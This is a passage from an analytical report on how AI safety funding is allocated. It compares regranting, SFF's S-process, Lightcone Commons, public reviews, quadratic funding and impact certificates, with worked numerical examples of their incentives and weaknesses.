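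Publicity also seems to make regrantors more careful. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker writes that fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues improved his decisions more than the size of the budget did. He had given to charity before, but with much less thought.

An applicant turned down by one regrantor can ask others, who may not know about the earlier refusals. This helps good projects survive a bad decision, but it also lets a harmful project get funded if just one regrantor misjudges it. Regrantors could tell one another why they refused, as one commenter wanted Coefficient to do with SFF. *Find funding fast* describes a public list of AI safety projects with their funding needs, references and endorsements. The list's first reviewers were three Manifund regrantors, so it saves applicants time but doesn't add many new opinions.

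Sometimes regrantors all like a project but don't fund it, because each hopes to save their own budget by letting another pay. Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" of this kind over Timaeus and Apollo. When several regrantors look into the same project, they repeat the work. If ten people each spend five hours on an application, they use 50 hours in total, and the applicant may have to answer the same questions ten times. Public notes reduce the repetition, but they also encourage people to copy the first opinion.

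Each grant made through regranting still has legal and administrative costs. If these come to $500, they add 50% to a $1,000 grant and 0.5% to a $100,000 grant. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its operating costs, which is about $700 on its average grant in the 2025 cycle but $25 on a $500 travel grant. Fees on larger grants therefore have to help cover the costs of smaller ones. Regranting spreads decisions across many people but leaves the legal work in one office, and that work was part of what strained the Long-Term Future Fund.

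### How much money regrantors could move

Manifund argues that regranting is far easier to expand than a foundation, because finding talented people and raising their budgets takes much less work than hiring, training and managing them. It also claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because most people who work in a field know a few projects that deserve money.

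Becker expects each regrantor to run out of good ideas faster than a central fund would, because one person hears about a limited number of projects and funding the best ones first makes the early grants look unusually strong. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations. This suggests adding regrantors before increasing each regrantor's budget. Manifund hopes to do some of both in 2026, giving about 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 more regrantors $50,000 each.

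Those budgets total $4 million, about a thousandth of the money that could reach AI safety in 2027 under the middle forecast. If each of the roughly 1,400 people estimated earlier to work in the field gave away $100,000, the total would be $140 million, or 3.5% of that money. Distributing $1 billion would take 1,000 regrantors with $1 million each. That was the average budget in the Future Fund's trial, where more than half of the regrantors had not made a grant by June.

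The parent fund would also have to choose those 1,000 regrantors, review their grants and decide whose budgets to renew. At 20 hours a year for each regrantor, this would take 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time staff. That is close to the eleven people we estimated Coefficient would need for $1 billion of ordinary grants. On these assumptions, regranting at that scale would save the parent fund little work, so it would be worth doing only if regrantors found better or different projects.

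Donors who want someone else to check the evaluators will have to wait. Giving What We Can assesses funds on behalf of donors, but the two funds it had relied on in this area, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, are closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that it approached eight possible replacements in 2026. Only one, which funds work on nuclear weapons, was ready for an evaluation.

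## Combining many evaluators' judgments: the S-process and quadratic funding

A regrantor decides alone where a budget goes. SFF instead shows the same applications to a group of part-time evaluators and uses software to combine their opinions into one list of grants. Quadratic funding draws on a much larger group, because anyone who donates a dollar gets some influence over a funder's money.

### How the S-process works

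SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the funder and evaluators can see which grants would follow from different opinions. Each evaluator draws a curve for each project, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curves usually slope down because a group spends its first money on what it needs most. The algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn, giving a small amount each time to the project that evaluator values most, given what each project has already received (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

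Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each direct half of $1 million in steps of $100,000. They are considering a policy group, a training course and a research lab. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do at each step.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: policy group | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: training course | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
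| Ana: research lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: policy group | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: training course | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: research lab | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the policy group, and Ben gives $100,000 to the lab. They do the same on their second turns. On the third turn, Ana gives to the course because she values its first $100,000 at 7 and the policy group's third at 6, while Ben stays with the lab. On the fourth turn, Ana goes back to the policy group, and Ben switches to the course because he values its second $100,000 at 4 and the lab's fourth at 3. Ana then gives her last $100,000 to the policy group, and Ben gives his to the lab. The policy group and the lab end up with $400,000 each, and the course with $200,000.

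If the software had averaged the two evaluators' numbers and funded the ten steps with the highest averages, the lab would have received $100,000 less and the course, which both evaluators like, $100,000 more. So the S-process favours projects that one evaluator loves over projects that everyone quite likes.

The same pattern appears in real grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2025 SFF had twelve evaluators in three tracks: six who considered everything, three with a special interest in freedom and three with a special interest in fairness. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, 30 of which got all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, was recommended for $1.6 million, 97% of it from the freedom track. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were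 also evaluators, but neither was on that track.

SFF also adds an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of all the evaluators' curves. In 2025 it directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total. In a few years, SFF could use it to test its own method by comparing the projects that the average favoured with those that depended on one or two enthusiasts. In the ICLR study described earlier, papers with one very enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers picked by lottery, which is a reason to run this comparison before trusting enthusiasts with much larger sums.

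An evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can't subtract money from it. If Ana believed the lab would speed up dangerous research, Ben's $400,000 would still go there unless she changed his mind or the funder stepped in. Evaluators can revise their curves as they talk. But even if Ana persuaded Ben to lower his numbers for the lab sharply, cutting the first three to 5, 3 and 2 and the last two to 1 and 0, only $100,000 would move from the lab to the course, because Ben still has $500,000 to spend and likes little else.

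### The funder's final say

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each evaluator direct more money. He might value the first million dollars directed by one evaluator more than the first million directed by another, and the software divides the budget accordingly. He can then adjust the final amounts.

These choices can lead to very different amounts than planned. SFF expected the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each in 2025, but the three freedom evaluators directed $14 million and the three fairness evaluators directed $1.8 million. The round's total was $34.3 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

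The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now routinely gives far more than it expected to. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024, and nine of them were near or above the top of the expected range. The yearly total rose from $2 million in 2019 to $24 million in 2024. For the main round of 2026, SFF again recruited twelve evaluators and expected to give $14 million to $28 million. As noted earlier, the round's total was $64 million. SFF was also due to announce grants from three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, by the end of November.

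The budget can grow this quickly because an evaluator's curve can cover more money than is currently available. If the evaluators have already estimated how much good a project's next $500,000 would do, the software can allocate another $10 million in seconds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses these curves to recommend further grants for other donors to make, beyond what Tallinn had funded. But an evaluator who expects a group to get $300,000 has little reason to think hard about what it would do with $3 million, so estimates for much larger grants may be little more than guesses.

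About 28% of the money recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. A pledge might offer one dollar for each dollar an organisation raises elsewhere. SFF hopes matching will make organisations less dependent on SFF. Applicants who accepted pledges also got a boost from the algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to raise.

### Speculation grants

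An S-process round takes six to eight months, a long wait for a small group. SFF therefore gives budgets to people it calls speculators, who can approve grants at any time. Most of these grants arrive within a month.

If the evaluators later recommend money for a project that a speculator has already funded, that money first replenishes the speculator's budget. For example, if a speculator gives $50,000 and the evaluators later recommend $200,000, the project receives another $150,000 and the speculator gets $50,000 to use again. Speculators who predict what a dozen evaluators will like can therefore keep making grants, whether or not those projects succeed.

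By the time of the 2025 announcement, projects had already received $6.2 million of the recommended money through speculation grants. Speculators had also given these projects another $0.6 million in excess of the evaluators' recommendations. The Secure AI Project, for instance, received $520,000 from speculators, but the evaluators' final recommendation was $383,000.

Speculators also largely decide which applications are evaluated in a round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Evaluators can add others, but rarely do. An unusual project therefore won't be considered unless a speculator supports it early or an evaluator looks for it.

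### Too many applications and a reason to bluff

Mowshowitz thinks the process was breaking down in 2026. He already knew many of the applicants but still couldn't keep track of more than 200 applications. SFF asked evaluators to return to every application several times, often for small tasks that he found fairly unproductive. He also found it strange to spend 30 hours directing an amount of money that could rival a person's lifetime earnings.

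He also found it hard to put everything that mattered into one number. The value of another dollar to a project depends on its staff, its other funders, its possible harms and how much it needs the money, and two evaluators can give the same number for different reasons.

The algorithm can also reward dishonesty. Suppose Ana pretends to see no value in the training course, expecting Ben to pay for it. Ben then gives the course $200,000, the same amount it received before. Ana's money all goes to the policy group, which ends up with $500,000, and the lab gets $300,000. By their own valuations in the table, Ana gains 2 points and Ben loses 3. If both of them did this, the course might get nothing even though they both value it.

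Mowshowitz agrees that people can game the S-process, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. The evaluators talk to one another, so one who praises a project in discussion and then gives it zeros will have to explain why. SFF also excludes people who try it. This works well in a group of twelve who know one another, but might not work among hundreds of strangers. Applicants also have reasons to exaggerate, and an evaluator with nine minutes for each application will often miss it.

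### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop SFF's software, launched Lightcone Commons in summer 2026 to open the S-process to other donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had already used it for a programme called Lightspeed Grants. According to *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each and took about eight months of staff time. The evaluators' pay came to about 1% of the $9.6 million it gave out. Habryka gave the poor pay for running the programme and a lawsuit from FTX as reasons for stopping.

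In Lightcone Commons, each evaluator writes a funding order, which lists where they would send money first, second and so on if they were the only funder. An evaluator might give the first $200,000 to a research lab, then split the next $300,000 between the lab and a policy group, at which point they think more money would do more good at a third project. Donors also write orders, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A donor might let one evaluator direct the first $500,000 and two others direct shares of the rest.

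When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while another is giving $1 million and would support it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. A donor can still save money by hiding interest in a popular project, but funding orders are visible to the other participants by default.

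| | SFF's main round, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | Every three months |
| From deadline to recommendations | About five months | Two months |
| First filter | Speculation grants | Staff read and label every application |
| What evaluators must read | At least a skim of every eligible application | Whatever they choose |
| Time asked of evaluators | 30 hours | 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 a round |

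The new rules address several of Mowshowitz's complaints. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know, don't have to attend meetings, and can reuse most of their work in the next round. Lightcone Commons gives no automatic boost for matching pledges. Donors can give selected people a budget for urgent grants. The next round repays that money, as with SFF's speculation grants.

Lightcone Commons charges donors a fee equal to 5% of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators. The largest donors get discounts. *Lightcone Commons*, the post that announced the platform, forecast a first round of about $20 million. By November the forecast was $45 million. At that size, the full 2% would come to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators. Pay at that level could attract people who would never take a full-time grantmaking job.

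An evaluator's fee depends on how much money donors send through them, not on how the grants turn out. An evaluator who writes persuasively or shares the donors' opinions will earn more than an equally good one who doesn't. If Lightcone Commons held back part of the fee and paid it two years later, after an outside review of the grants, evaluators would have a stronger reason to be right, though they might find that arrangement less attractive.

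Donors still have to decide whom to trust. Habryka suggests that donors who don't already know the evaluators spend about ten hours, mainly reading their assessments and watching their debates. Donors who want to choose projects themselves should allow about 50 hours. This could suit an Anthropic employee with several million dollars to give and a demanding job. Donors can look at everything and leave without giving, but once they lock in their grants, they have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons permanently excludes donors who miss this deadline.

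No participant can veto another's grant. If each of fifteen independent evaluators has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, as assumed earlier, there is a 54% chance that at least one will back it. The project would still need a donor who follows that evaluator. Other evaluators can write warnings that donors will see, but the platform's rules don't require anyone to read them before paying.

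Lightcone Commons aimed to announce its first recommendations around 22 October and had decided the round's grants by mid-November. It has also begun to host specialised funds. Its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought and also enters them in the ordinary round, so applicants can seek money from both with one proposal.

### Whether part-time evaluators can replace full-time ones

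Scott Alexander has asked Coefficient Giving why a funder with dozens of full-time staff says it is short of grantmakers. His question is harder to dismiss given SFF's record, which shows that twelve people can direct $64 million in their spare time.

At 30 hours each, SFF's evaluators would have spent 360 hours on the main round, or one hour for every $178,000. Coefficient averages about one hour for every $5,000. Even at 100 hours each, the SFF evaluators would have moved more than ten times as much money per hour as Coefficient. The comparison leaves out the hours spent by the speculators and SFF's staff, but including them is unlikely to close a gap that large.

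The speed doesn't show that the grants were equally good. The earlier rule for when to stop checking gives a rough idea of how much work SFF skips. The average grant listed in 2025 was about $390,000. If an investigator's hour is worth $1,000 and the other earlier assumptions hold, a grant of that size justifies about 17 hours of checking. For 88 grants, that makes about 1,500 hours, roughly four times what twelve evaluators can do in 30 hours each. Many of the recipients were well known, so the need is probably lower.

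The missing 1,100 hours or so are only about seven months' work for one person. SFF could hire one or two full-time investigators to call references, check budgets, and share the results with all twelve evaluators. This would be much cheaper than replacing the evaluators with permanent staff, and would probably help them more than another round of skimming.

Part-time evaluators also rely on what they and others learn in full-time jobs. Many run organisations or write about the field for a living, so they know the applicants. They can also see which groups Coefficient has funded, and treat that as a sign that somebody has already checked those groups. If every funder relied on part-time evaluators, there would be fewer careful investigations for them to use.

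Muehlhauser replied to Alexander that, in its rounds, SFF mostly responds to applications. SFF's evaluators can invite people to apply. For example, while serving as an evaluator, Shapira (2026) used *URGENT* to ask readers with projects on AI risk to apply. But inviting an application is much less work than active grantmaking. In 2024, SFF set up a separate Initiative Committee to make grants without waiting for proposals, which suggests that it also saw something the S-process couldn't do.

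A funder that only wants to give more to established groups could still hire a dozen informed people for a month. They would scrutinize each grant less than full-time staff would, but the funder would not have to wait a year to fill full-time positions.

### Reviews that anyone can read

SFF's evaluators discuss applicants in private, but reviewers on grantmaking.ai, a website that Matt Brooks and a small team launched in 2026, do so publicly. The site lists AI safety organisations, projects and individual researchers, along with how much money they need and what reviewers think of them. New donors can use the list without knowing anyone in the field, and applicants don't have to explain themselves separately to each donor.

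The site's first grant round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, the reviewers include Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marcus Abramovitch. Abramovitch had earlier doubted that grantmakers were overworked. Individuals could apply without a charity or company behind them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* gave 13 July as the priority deadline. Brooks's team wanted to make decisions within weeks and, if the first round went well, give about $1 million a month.

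It is too early to know whether the funded projects will succeed. Even at $12 million a year, the programme would be 0.3% of the middle forecast of $4 billion for 2027. It may do more good by helping funders find evaluators, because people who have never made a grant can publish reviews that funders can later compare with results.

Public reviews also make it easier for reviewers to copy one another. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 60% chance of judging a project correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 73% of the time. If the other eight follow the first, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, although all nine will seem to agree. Commenting on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, a reader suggested collecting first opinions privately and then opening the discussion. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another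 but decided not to for the first round. Hiding the scores until everyone had voted would take almost no effort, and the change between first and final scores would show how much reviewers influence one another.

Because reviews are public, reviewers also can't include confidential complaints and may be reluctant to criticise someone they will meet at the next conference. Donors using the site for larger grants would still need to call people privately.

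### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed quadratic funding in 2018 with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A large funder puts up a pool of money, and the public decides how to divide it by making small donations. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, it receives:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The pool pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, including $9,900 from the pool. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with nothing from the pool.

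The formula is meant to correct for selfishness. Many people may benefit from a piece of free software, but each has a reason to let others pay. If *S* is the sum of the square roots of the donations, an extra dollar from a donor who has given *c* raises the project's total by *S*/√*c*. A donor who cares only about their own benefit will keep giving until a further dollar for the project is worth √*c*/*S* to them. Across all the donors, these values add up to *S*/*S*, or 1, so the project's last dollar is worth exactly $1 to the donors as a group, which is where an economist would want funding to stop.

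This argument doesn't fit AI safety well, because most donors are trying to help everyone. If each of 100 donors counts the benefit to all of humanity, the formula counts the same benefit 100 times. Funding would then continue until the last dollar did only one cent's worth of good. Quadratic funding also depends on donors being able to tell whether a project is useful. People who use software know whether it works, but few people can judge whether a paper on interpretability has made an AI disaster less likely.

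Fake accounts are a more basic problem. If someone divides a donation equally among *n* accounts, the project receives *n* times the donation. One person who splits $100 among 100 accounts directs $10,000 to the project instead of $100. If the project is their own, they get their $100 back as part of that total.

Most funders have a limited pool and shrink all the matches to fit it, so fraud takes money from honest projects. Suppose the pool is $10,000 and an honest project has 100 real donors of $1. A cheat who makes $1 donations from 200 fake accounts would take about $8,000, leaving about $2,000 for the honest project. Checking identities makes this harder, but it doesn't stop 200 real people from agreeing to support one another's projects.

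### What happened at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, mostly for Ethereum, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and has distributed tens of millions of dollars. It has had to deal with fake accounts for most of that time. Some people used them to increase their own projects' matches, while others made many tiny donations through them because they expected cryptocurrency projects to reward past donors with free tokens and wanted to qualify several times.

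Gitcoin responded with software and human reviewers that looked for suspicious accounts, and later with a system that scores how likely a donor is to be a unique person. It also changed the formula to reduce the match for pairs of donors who support the same projects suspiciously often. This is possible because the match is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair adding twice the square root of the product of their gifts. In the example with 100 donors of $1, 4,950 pairs each add $2, which gives the $9,900. Reducing the match for such pairs catches some rings of fake accounts, but it also penalises real communities whose members agree.

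Honest donors can distort the results too, because the formula favors projects with many donors. Before any limit, it sets a project's total funding at $1 million if 1,000 people give $1 each, but at only $10,000 if ten experts give the same $1,000 in $100 donations. In a round in early 2020, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum drew one of the largest matches in a new category for media, and people argued about whether it deserved the money. In AI safety, a well-known podcast would easily get more matching money than a small group working on computer security, and a confidential policy project couldn't take part.

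A funder could avoid fake accounts by letting only people it knows take part, and those people wouldn't need to spend their own money. In quadratic voting, each person gets a fixed number of credits, and the number of credits they use on a project is the square of the votes they cast for it. With 100 credits, an evaluator can cast ten votes for one project or five votes for each of four. Evaluators can show how strongly they favor a project, but each extra vote for it uses more credits than the last. A funder with 50 advisers and a few hours of each one's time could use this method to decide quickly which applications deserve a full investigation. It is less useful for setting the size of a grant, because evaluators can't use votes to say that a group would spend $200,000 well but not $2 million.

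## Paying for results afterwards: impact certificates and retroactive funding

Investigators, regrantors and part-time evaluators all have to judge a project before they know how it will turn out. With retroactive funding, a funder waits for the results and pays for what worked. Scott Alexander argues in *Impact Markets* (2022) that judging projects afterwards is much easier, because anyone can see that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't.

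But founders have to pay salaries before they have results. Impact certificates are meant to supply the money for this. A certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project's good effects. The founder sells it to an investor at the start, and if the project succeeds, a funder may buy it from the investor at a higher price.

### From a $10,000 experiment to hypercerts

Two researchers, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, announced the first test in *$10k of experimental EA funding* in 2015. They offered to buy certificates for good work that people had already done. Their project, The Impact Purchase (2015), drew eight submissions in its first round, including research, translation, teaching and party planning. They warned that their evaluations were very rough, because such small sums didn't justify spending much time on each one.

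In one purchase, Christiano and Grace bought half of the impact of Ben Kuhn's literature review on donation matching. Kuhn then told readers to give him only half as much credit for the good deed as before. Christiano and Grace reckoned that their price implied about $1,200 for an investigation of that quality. By December they had spent half of the $10,000. They cut the application for the last round to one sentence, an optional link and a price (*Final round of the impact purchase*, 2015).

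Because funders bought only finished work, founders had to find their own starting money. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, suggested that successful small projects could grow gradually, or that the people doing the work or interested philanthropists could pay at first. In Alexander's later version, investors hoping for a profit provide the starting money.

Hypercerts, which originated at the technology company Protocol Labs in 2022, are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain, a shared public database. Each one lists who did the work, what they did and when, and its owner can sell fractions of it. The record makes it harder to sell the same work twice, but it can't show that the work did any good.

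### One certificate from first sale to last

In 2023 Alexander and Manifund ran a market for small forecasting projects, including OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for university students. The table shows what happened to OPTIC's certificate, using the payments in Alexander's *Impact market mini grants results* (2023).

| Step | Price of the whole certificate | Who owned or received what |
|---|---|---|
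| First sale | About $5,000 | Saul Munn, one of the three founders, kept 22%. Domenic Denicola paid $3,306 for about 66%, and two others bought the rest |
| Pilot tournament, April 2023 | No sale | 31 students competed, and the organisers planned three more events |
| Final purchase, October 2023 | $9,200 | Denicola received $6,072, Munn $2,024 and the other two about $1,100 |

Denicola made 84% in about six months. If the tournament had failed, he could have lost his $3,306, and the final buyers would have paid nothing. He did what a grantmaker normally does, which was to judge beforehand whether a few students could organise a tournament. Alexander and four other judges only had to decide what the tournament was worth once it had happened.

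A final buyer can base its price on the grant it would have made beforehand. *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander's call for applications to the grants programme he runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. If the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate once the conference has gone well.

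An investor who also puts the chance at 50% would only break even on average. One who knows the organisers and puts it at 75% would expect to get back $30,000 on a $20,000 investment. An investor who wants a 10% annual return on money tied up for two years would have to put the chance at 60.5% or higher. So buying makes sense only for investors who think they know something the funder doesn't.

Funders can gain too. In another of Alexander's examples, one in four of the $1 million projects a funder picks succeeds, so each success costs the funder $4 million. An investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million per success. If the funder pays the investor between $2 million and $4 million for each success, both gain.

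### What the trials bought

In the 2023 market, investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects, and the judges valued the results at $21,125. Alexander and Manifund then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125. Only three projects made money for their investors. The best was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, whose certificate rose from $300 to $7,500. Its teacher had sold the whole certificate, so the investor received all of the gain.

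Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he disagreed with the investors' choices. Their largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidising bets on a prediction market, which the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets as a newspaper. Its founder, who had valued it at $20,000, built it anyway with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grantmaker could have offered him a smaller grant.

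Manifund struggled to interest investors in its later trials.

| Trial | Projects | Investors' money | Final purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Impact Purchase, 2015 | Eight submissions in the first round | None | $10,000 planned |
| Forecasting projects, 2023 | 18 | $33,220 | About $31,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest, 2023 | 5 essays | No total published | None of the five won a prize |
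| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 | Little | $16,000 |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | 12 | About $50,000 | None announced by October 2025 |

In the essay contest, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings, but most refused. In its review of 2023, Manifund rated this trial 2 out of 10. Essays may be a poor fit for certificates because the author has already done the work before an investor arrives. The Manifold Community Fund paid for projects useful to Manifold, a prediction market site. Its best projects had no early investment, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

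The 2024 market was the most ambitious. Alexander gave ordinary grants to 33 projects and let the rejected applicants sell certificates. Five funders agreed to consider buying the certificates of projects that succeeded: SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, two other funds run by EA Funds, and a future round of ACX Grants. Together they gave between $5 million and $33 million a year. When Astral Codex Ten announced its next grants in October 2025, Alexander hadn't yet dealt with the certificates, and nobody seems to have published any purchases since. The Long-Term Future Fund has now closed, so anyone who bought a certificate hoping to sell it to that fund has lost a likely buyer.

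Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has paid for results on a much larger scale, without investors or certificates. It gave $1 million to 58 projects in its first round, in 2021. In the third, which ended in early 2024, fewer than 150 voters had more than 600 applications to consider. They divided 30 million of the network's own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. In the next round, voters chose among measures of how much people used a project, and software turned their choices into payments. That can work for software on a public network, where anyone can count the users, but AI safety has no similar count.

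### Why investors would back a harmful project

The main objection to impact certificates is that they reward gambling with other people's safety. Suppose a project costs 1 and has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm:

expected value = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

A certificate can't be worth less than nothing, because nobody can make its owner pay for the harm. If a funder pays full value for a good result, the expected price is:

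expected price = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that investors can profit from funding a project that leaves the world worse off. In their example, investors make an average profit of 4 after paying the cost of 1. The project's certificate could sell for a high price even if everyone agreed that the project was a bad idea.

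Ordinary grants have a milder version of the problem. One mistaken funder can pay for a harmful project, as in the unilateralist's curse. But that funder has to believe the project is good, while an investor in certificates only has to believe it might turn out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about fields like AI safety, where a project can spread dangerous information, run a dangerous experiment or intensify the race between AI companies.

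Denis Drescher and colleagues, who ran a small certificate market, replied that prize contests and ordinary companies create the same incentive without routinely causing catastrophes. Limited liability, for example, lets shareholders keep a company's profits but lose no more than their stake if it does great harm. Alexander answers that many companies do make the world worse, and that charities should hold themselves to a higher standard. The trials can't settle this, because student tournaments and prediction market tools had little chance of doing serious harm.

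### Whether the remedies work

A good remedy would make the harmful project unprofitable without discouraging good long shots. The table compares the harmful project with a long shot that also costs 1 and has a 20% chance of doing 20 units of good and an 80% chance of doing nothing. It shows investors' average profit on each if all buyers follow the rule and judge correctly.

| Rule | Harmful project | Good long shot |
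|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | +4 | +3 |
| Buyers pay the lower of the expected value at the start and the actual result | −1 | −0.2 |
| Buyers refuse projects that had a negative expected value at the start, and otherwise pay for results | −1 | +3 |
| Buyers never pay more than twice the cost | 0 | −0.6 |
| The issuer loses a deposit of 8 if the project does harm | 0 | +3 |
| The issuer pays for all the harm | −6 | +3 |

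Drescher proposed paying for a project according to its expected value when it started. In a discussion under *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, he said the incentive problem had been his main headache for months and doubted that his five remedies would be enough. The strictest form of his rule stops the harmful project but also makes the long shot unprofitable, because the buyer pays only 4 for a success that happens one time in five. The long shot stays profitable if buyers refuse only projects that were harmful in expectation.

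But both rules require buyers to estimate the project's original expected value, which is the kind of forecast certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. Buyers would also be estimating it after seeing the project succeed, when the danger is easy to underestimate. If they put the chance of harm at 25% instead of 50%, they would calculate an expected value of 2.5. Under the strict rule they would pay 2.5, giving investors an average return of 1.25 for a cost of 1. Under the looser rule they would pay the full 10, and the remedy would have no effect.

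Rules agreed among buyers work only if nearly everyone follows them. Investors in the harmful project break even if there is a 20% chance that somebody will ignore the rules and pay 10 for a good result. If each of ten possible buyers independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 40%, and investors can expect to receive twice what they spend. If success would be worth 100 instead of 10, investors break even at a 2% chance.

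Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect careless buyers to appear because a rule like "buy impact that you like" is much easier to understand and spread than a more careful rule. Drescher and colleagues doubt that investors would put much money into a project whose certificates the major funders have said they won't buy, just because another buyer might appear later. Drescher and colleagues may be right while a few known funders buy all the certificates, but it would be much harder to know what every buyer will do if there were thousands of new donors.

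Making issuers liable gives them a reason to care about the harm. One commenter suggested that they put down a deposit, which a funder could destroy if the project turned out badly. For the harmful project, the deposit would have to be more than eight times the project's cost, or over $400,000 for a $50,000 project. Few founders could afford that, and those with good projects would have to put it down too unless somebody first decided which projects were risky.

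Another suggestion was compulsory insurance, with the insurer estimating the danger at the start and a trusted board assessing the harm afterwards. The harmful project would need a premium of at least 10, twice the project's expected price, so nobody would fund it. This works only for harms an insurer can pay for, which excludes the worst harms from AI. Insurers also have no past cases from which to estimate how likely those harms are.

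Betting against harmful projects doesn't help either. If a harmful project's certificate has a 10% chance of earning $1 million, its expected value is $100,000, and anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

The surest remedy is to exclude risky projects. Alexander planned to screen applicants before the 2024 market and remove any that might do severe harm, and he named AI safety as one of the two most dangerous areas. Drescher and colleagues said they could delete certificates or shut down their site at any time. These controls require someone to run the market, so Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about decentralised markets. But screening requires someone to read every proposal, and a market that excluded AI safety could not fund work in the field.

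Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also wanted any funding for building these markets to be paid in advance, not retroactively. Someone who hopes to sell the credit for creating a market has the same incentive to gamble as the market's investors. Drescher's team had already accepted entries about impact markets in its own prize round, but offered to exclude them from later rounds.

### Buyers, credit and delay

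Manifund found final buyers the hardest to recruit, because most donors think about what their money will make happen next. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* sought buyers from outside effective altruism, for example in biology and social science, but the five that agreed were all in the effective altruism community or close to it. In a market this small, the same people take on several roles. In the 2023 trial, Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen was an investor, a judge and a final buyer for one project, and that project also benefited Manifold, a company he had helped to found.

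Promising a fixed sum for final purchases isn't enough if investors don't know how many others will compete for it. Alexander gives the example of a funder that sets aside $1 million. If investors spend $1 million on certificates, they break even on average, but if they spend $10 million, they get back 10% of it. An open-ended promise avoids this problem, but the funder may change its leaders or priorities before the project ends.

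SFF's speculation grants come closest to solving the problem, because SFF commits in advance to replenish the budgets of speculators who choose well. But the speculators make no profit, and the evaluators still mostly judge plans rather than results.

Few people traded certificates between the first and last sale. Manifund tried software that always quoted a price, so sellers didn't have to wait for a buyer. This increased trading, but prices were too high because nobody could bet against a project. Founders and investors also found the auctions, valuations and shares confusing.

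The law limits who can take part. A lawyer told Alexander that certificates were unregistered securities, which Americans could sell only to investors who, roughly, earned more than $200,000 a year. Manifund opened the 2024 market to everyone by paying winnings as money that investors could only give to charity. This made investors much like regrantors whose budgets grow when they choose well, but it removed the personal profit that could attract professional investors.

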